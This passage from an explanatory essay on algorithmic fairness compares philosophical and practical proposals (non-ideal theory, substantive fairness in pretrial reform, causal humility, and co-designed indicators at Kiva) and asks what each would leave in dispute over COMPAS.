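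| Conception | Young driver pays | Older driver pays | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance solidarity: people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck | $900 | $500 | Whether people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims in every group |
| Risk solidarity: everyone shares all the risks | $700 | $700 | How much premiums differ, and whether everyone can afford them |

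Each conception leads directly to a measure, and the measure for chance solidarity is a form of sufficiency. Most people accept chance solidarity for car insurance, while many countries use something like risk solidarity for health insurance. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that chance solidarity may conflict with Rawls's theory, because the least advantaged might do better with more subsidy than it allows. They expect choosing between conceptions to remain difficult, and recommend that assessors at least say which one they chose and why.

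Some later proposals also include a warning against expecting one metric to capture fairness. A lottery for jobs would give everyone an equal chance, but most people also want employers to choose on merit. An assessor would therefore also need to check a hiring tool's accuracy.

### Starting from an unjust world

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton argued that the trouble starts with the method, not the choice of theory. In political philosophy, "ideal theory" means describing a perfectly just society and judging the real one by how far it falls short. Fazelpour and Lipton think most fairness research does this on a small scale. A researcher imagines a world where some rate is equal across groups, measures how far the real world is from it, and adjusts a model to narrow the gap.

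The distance from statistical parity doesn't explain how a gap arose. In American universities, white students are underrepresented compared with East Asian students, and Black students are underrepresented compared with white students. A test of statistical parity counts both gaps as the same kind of failure. But the gap between Black and white students comes from a well-documented history of discrimination against Black people, while East Asian students are ahead of white students despite facing discrimination. A university that responded to both gaps in the same way would make a serious mistake.

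Reducing the distance can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Lipton and two colleagues had earlier used data on graduate admissions in computer science to study training methods that forbid a model to use gender but require it to admit men and women at equal rates. Such a model has to rely on clues to gender, such as an applicant's field.

| | Women who apply | Men who apply | Admission rate before | Admission rate after |
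| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-computer interaction | 80 | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| Machine learning | 20 | 80 | 40% | 30% |

Before the change, the department admits 24 women and 36 men. Afterwards it admits 30 of each, achieving statistical parity without considering anyone's gender. But the chance of admission for a woman who applies in machine learning, where women are scarcest, falls from 40% to 30%, while the chance for a man in human-computer interaction rises. Over time, the policy might also steer women away from machine learning.

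The distance also doesn't show who should act. If girls get a worse education and employers then hire fewer women, it doesn't show how much of the disparity an employer should correct. Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does their duty, so they say little about what one person owes when others haven't done theirs. Fazelpour and Lipton make the same point about the impossibility proofs. A decision-maker controls only the predictions, while the base rates result from many other people's actions over a long time, so it's hardly surprising that no set of predictions removes every disparity at once.

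"Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective" recommends non-ideal theory, which starts with a reasonable complaint from the people affected. According to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose approach the paper follows, the next steps are to find the cause of the problem and work out who is responsible for changing it. Ideals serve only as hypotheses about what might help. For example, if race-blind admissions left the effects of past discrimination in place, that would be a reason to give up race-blindness as a guide to policy, however attractive it seems for a perfect society.

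This states the problem better than a parity condition does, because it includes causes, consequences and responsibilities, but it is much harder to act on. Fazelpour and Lipton say that we still need a coherent framework for deciding when a particular decision-maker should intervene, and they don't supply one. An admissions officer who accepts their argument will know what to investigate, but may have to choose this year's students before finishing the investigation. Even the first step needs some moral standard, since people disagree about which complaints are reasonable.

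### Changing what a score leads to

Ben Green, who had criticised the field's assumptions with Hu in 2018, proposed a more practical way to widen the question in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021). Green recommends replacing the usual approach, "formal algorithmic fairness", with "substantive algorithmic fairness". Reformers would first examine the social hierarchy behind a disparity and the structure of the decision that turns that disparity into a harm, and only then ask whether an algorithm would help. Green doesn't want to turn substantive equality into another formula, and accepts that formal criteria are sometimes appropriate.

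Green applies the method to pretrial reform. The algebra from the COMPAS dispute shows why it could work there. The criteria conflict only if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, and the conflict matters only because a high score has serious consequences. A county could therefore try to change the base rates or the consequences instead of the score.

| Source of the harm | What a county might do | Effect on the conflict |
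| --- | --- | --- |
| Social hierarchy, which gives groups different rates of rearrest | Stop patrolling Black neighbourhoods more heavily for minor offences; fund housing and drug treatment | If base rates become more equal, the criteria conflict less |
| Decision structure, which sends people with high scores to jail | Release most defendants; offer reminders and transport to court; shorten detention | The gap in error rates remains but does less harm |

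Chouldechova's measure of the burden makes the second approach easy to calculate. In the earlier example, with penalties of two and twelve months, the extra burden on one group's non-reoffenders averaged a month and a half. If the county cut the long penalty to four months, it would fall to 0.3 months, even with the same scores and the same fifteen-point gap in false positive rates:

(4 − 2) × 0.15 = 0.3

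After such reforms, the county would no longer be deciding which error rates to equalise before jailing people. An algorithm might still be useful, perhaps for finding defendants who need help getting to court.

"Escape" slightly overstates what this method does, because the theorem still applies to whatever decisions remain, and some defendants are dangerous. The method also requires a view about which hierarchies are unjust and how much risk the public should accept from people awaiting trial. Someone who thinks detention prevents a lot of serious crime would reject most of the second row, but they would be disagreeing about bail policy, which voters can understand and legislators can change.

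### How much can a causal model settle?

Both non-ideal theory and Green's approach depend on knowing why a gap exists. Causal methods, such as the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, are meant to explain this. With them, an analyst can break a disparity into the paths by which a trait might affect an outcome, then classify some paths as discrimination and others as legitimate.

Suppose women at a company earn $10,000 less than men on average, and $6,000 of this gap arises because more women work in lower-paid jobs. If they freely chose those jobs, the company may have to explain only the other $4,000. If managers steered them into those jobs, it has to explain the full $10,000. A causal model can separate the $6,000 from the $4,000, but someone still has to judge whether the part due to job type is legitimate.

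In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) are concerned about how much weight institutions give to such findings. They use "causal authority" for the influence a causal explanation gains when an institution relies on it to assign responsibility or justify a decision. They worry that this influence can exceed the evidence, especially when a cautious technical result reaches a manager through an auditor's summary.

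Causal evidence can be fragile. In one test, three standard causal discovery methods, which use statistical patterns to infer which variables affect which others, gave different results on a well-known dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One method (PC) found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones, including paths through marital status and working hours. Another (GES) found a direct path from sex but none from race. The third (FCI) left most of the relationships unresolved, and the only clear path it found to income from the traits examined was from marital status. No clear path from any of these traits to income appeared in all three results.

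An analyst who used only GES might report that race does not affect income, but the result shows only that this method found no path from race to income in these data. The data contain no direct information on discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to good schools, so the method could easily miss a path through any of these.

Zanna and colleagues propose four rules for causal claims about fairness. Analysts should disclose the assumptions that matter, leave their claims open to challenge and accept "unresolved" as a proper finding, and institutions should act in proportion to the evidence. A "Causal Card" would accompany each claim and record its context, the models considered, their assumptions and omissions, the finding's stability and status, and the institution's response. A risk of serious discrimination may justify extra precautions even while the finding is uncertain.

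These rules are sensible, but they govern claims about a problem and don't identify one. Zanna and colleagues say that causal fairness "relocates rather than removes normative judgment", and this is true of their own proposal too. They give no general rule for deciding which causal models are plausible enough to compare, and they have not yet tested the cards with auditors or managers. An institution that disliked a finding could probably produce a rival model and call the matter unresolved. Zanna and colleagues recognise that institutions may exaggerate uncertainty when it suits them, though a card would at least show this.

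### Asking the people involved

Another response to disagreement is to ask people what they think is fair. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues did this at Kiva, an American nonprofit that lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers. About 6 million people in 79 countries had borrowed $2.4 billion through Kiva by early 2026. Kiva's software affects which borrowers get funded because it recommends loans to lenders on the website.

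The researchers held three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two one-hour sessions on Zoom. Nine Kiva employees from five departments took part. They discussed how to arrange search results fairly for a new lender in the first session, and recommendations in emails to existing lenders in the second. Participants listed everything that seemed relevant, chose the three most important factors, and considered how each would affect borrowers, lenders and Kiva's local partners.

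Many of their concerns were unrelated to equal rates. One employee said that lenders would probably choose a borrower with a large, clear photograph of a smiling face, which seemed unfair to other borrowers. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. A third wondered how far Kiva should "play God" by deciding which loans deserved attention. The researchers sorted these concerns using organizational justice, a theory of workplace fairness.

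| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Examples of indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactional | Whether Kiva portrays and informs people respectfully | Borrowers' age and gender; emotion in photographs; quality of information |
| Procedural | Whether decisions are consistent and open, and leave people some control | Time left to fund a loan; share of lenders who search for themselves; users' opinions of the recommendations |
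| Distributive | Whether the results are fair to everyone involved | Risk to lenders compared with benefit to borrowers; feedback on whether results seem fair |

Kiva plans to put such indicators on a dashboard for its staff. The researchers hope the indicators will help employees with different priorities discuss the same evidence, but do not expect full agreement. None of the indicators comes with a level that counts as fair. One participant wasn't sure whether the speed of loan funding was a measure of fairness at all, and another said that Kiva probably needed "a framework, for thinking about fairness".

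The main weakness is that no borrowers or lenders took part, so employees had to speak for them. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that reaching borrowers in so many countries and languages would have been difficult. These obstacles are real, but the absence of both groups may have affected the results. One of the most popular indicators was how many lenders lend again. Participants argued that repeat lending means more funded borrowers, which is plausible, but Kiva would also want repeat lending for its own benefit. Borrowers whose photographs never attract lenders might have chosen a different indicator.

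The discussion was also about how to recommend loans, not whether to use recommendations. Benefit recipients on Amsterdam's Participation Council said the city should not build the fraud model at all. A company that consults only its own staff is unlikely to hear that objection.

### What would remain in dispute over COMPAS?

None of these proposals would have ended the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, but each would have changed its subject.

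| Proposal | What the court would have to work out | What people could still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributive justice framework | How much harm detention and crime do, and who has a claim | The size of the harms, and whether future victims count |
| Metrics from Rawls | Which mistake does most damage to the worst-off | Whether Rawls was right, and who is worst off |
| Non-ideal theory | Why Black defendants have more rearrests, and who can change that | How much of the remedy is the court's job |
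| Substantive algorithmic fairness | Whether a high score should lead to jail | How much risk the public should accept |
| Causal humility | How well the evidence supports each explanation of the gap | Which explanations are plausible, and which paths are discriminatory |
| Co-design | What the participants consider fair | Who takes part, and whose view prevails |

Buijsman's method gives the most definite instructions, but only to people who already accept Rawls. Non-ideal theory and Green's approach specify a problem most fully, because they direct attention to the causes of unequal rearrest rates and the damage done by detention. Under either, the court would have to consider much more than the information in a confusion matrix. The distributive framework and co-design mostly give people a better way to argue about the problem.

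Moving a disagreement can still be useful if the disagreement becomes easier to investigate. Researchers can follow borrowers to learn how much a default hurts them, or compare arrests in areas with heavier and lighter policing. Stevenson and Mayson's survey on jail and crime provides the kind of number the distributive framework needs. But such a survey cannot establish whether a defendant who would have committed another crime has any claim against being jailed for it in advance.
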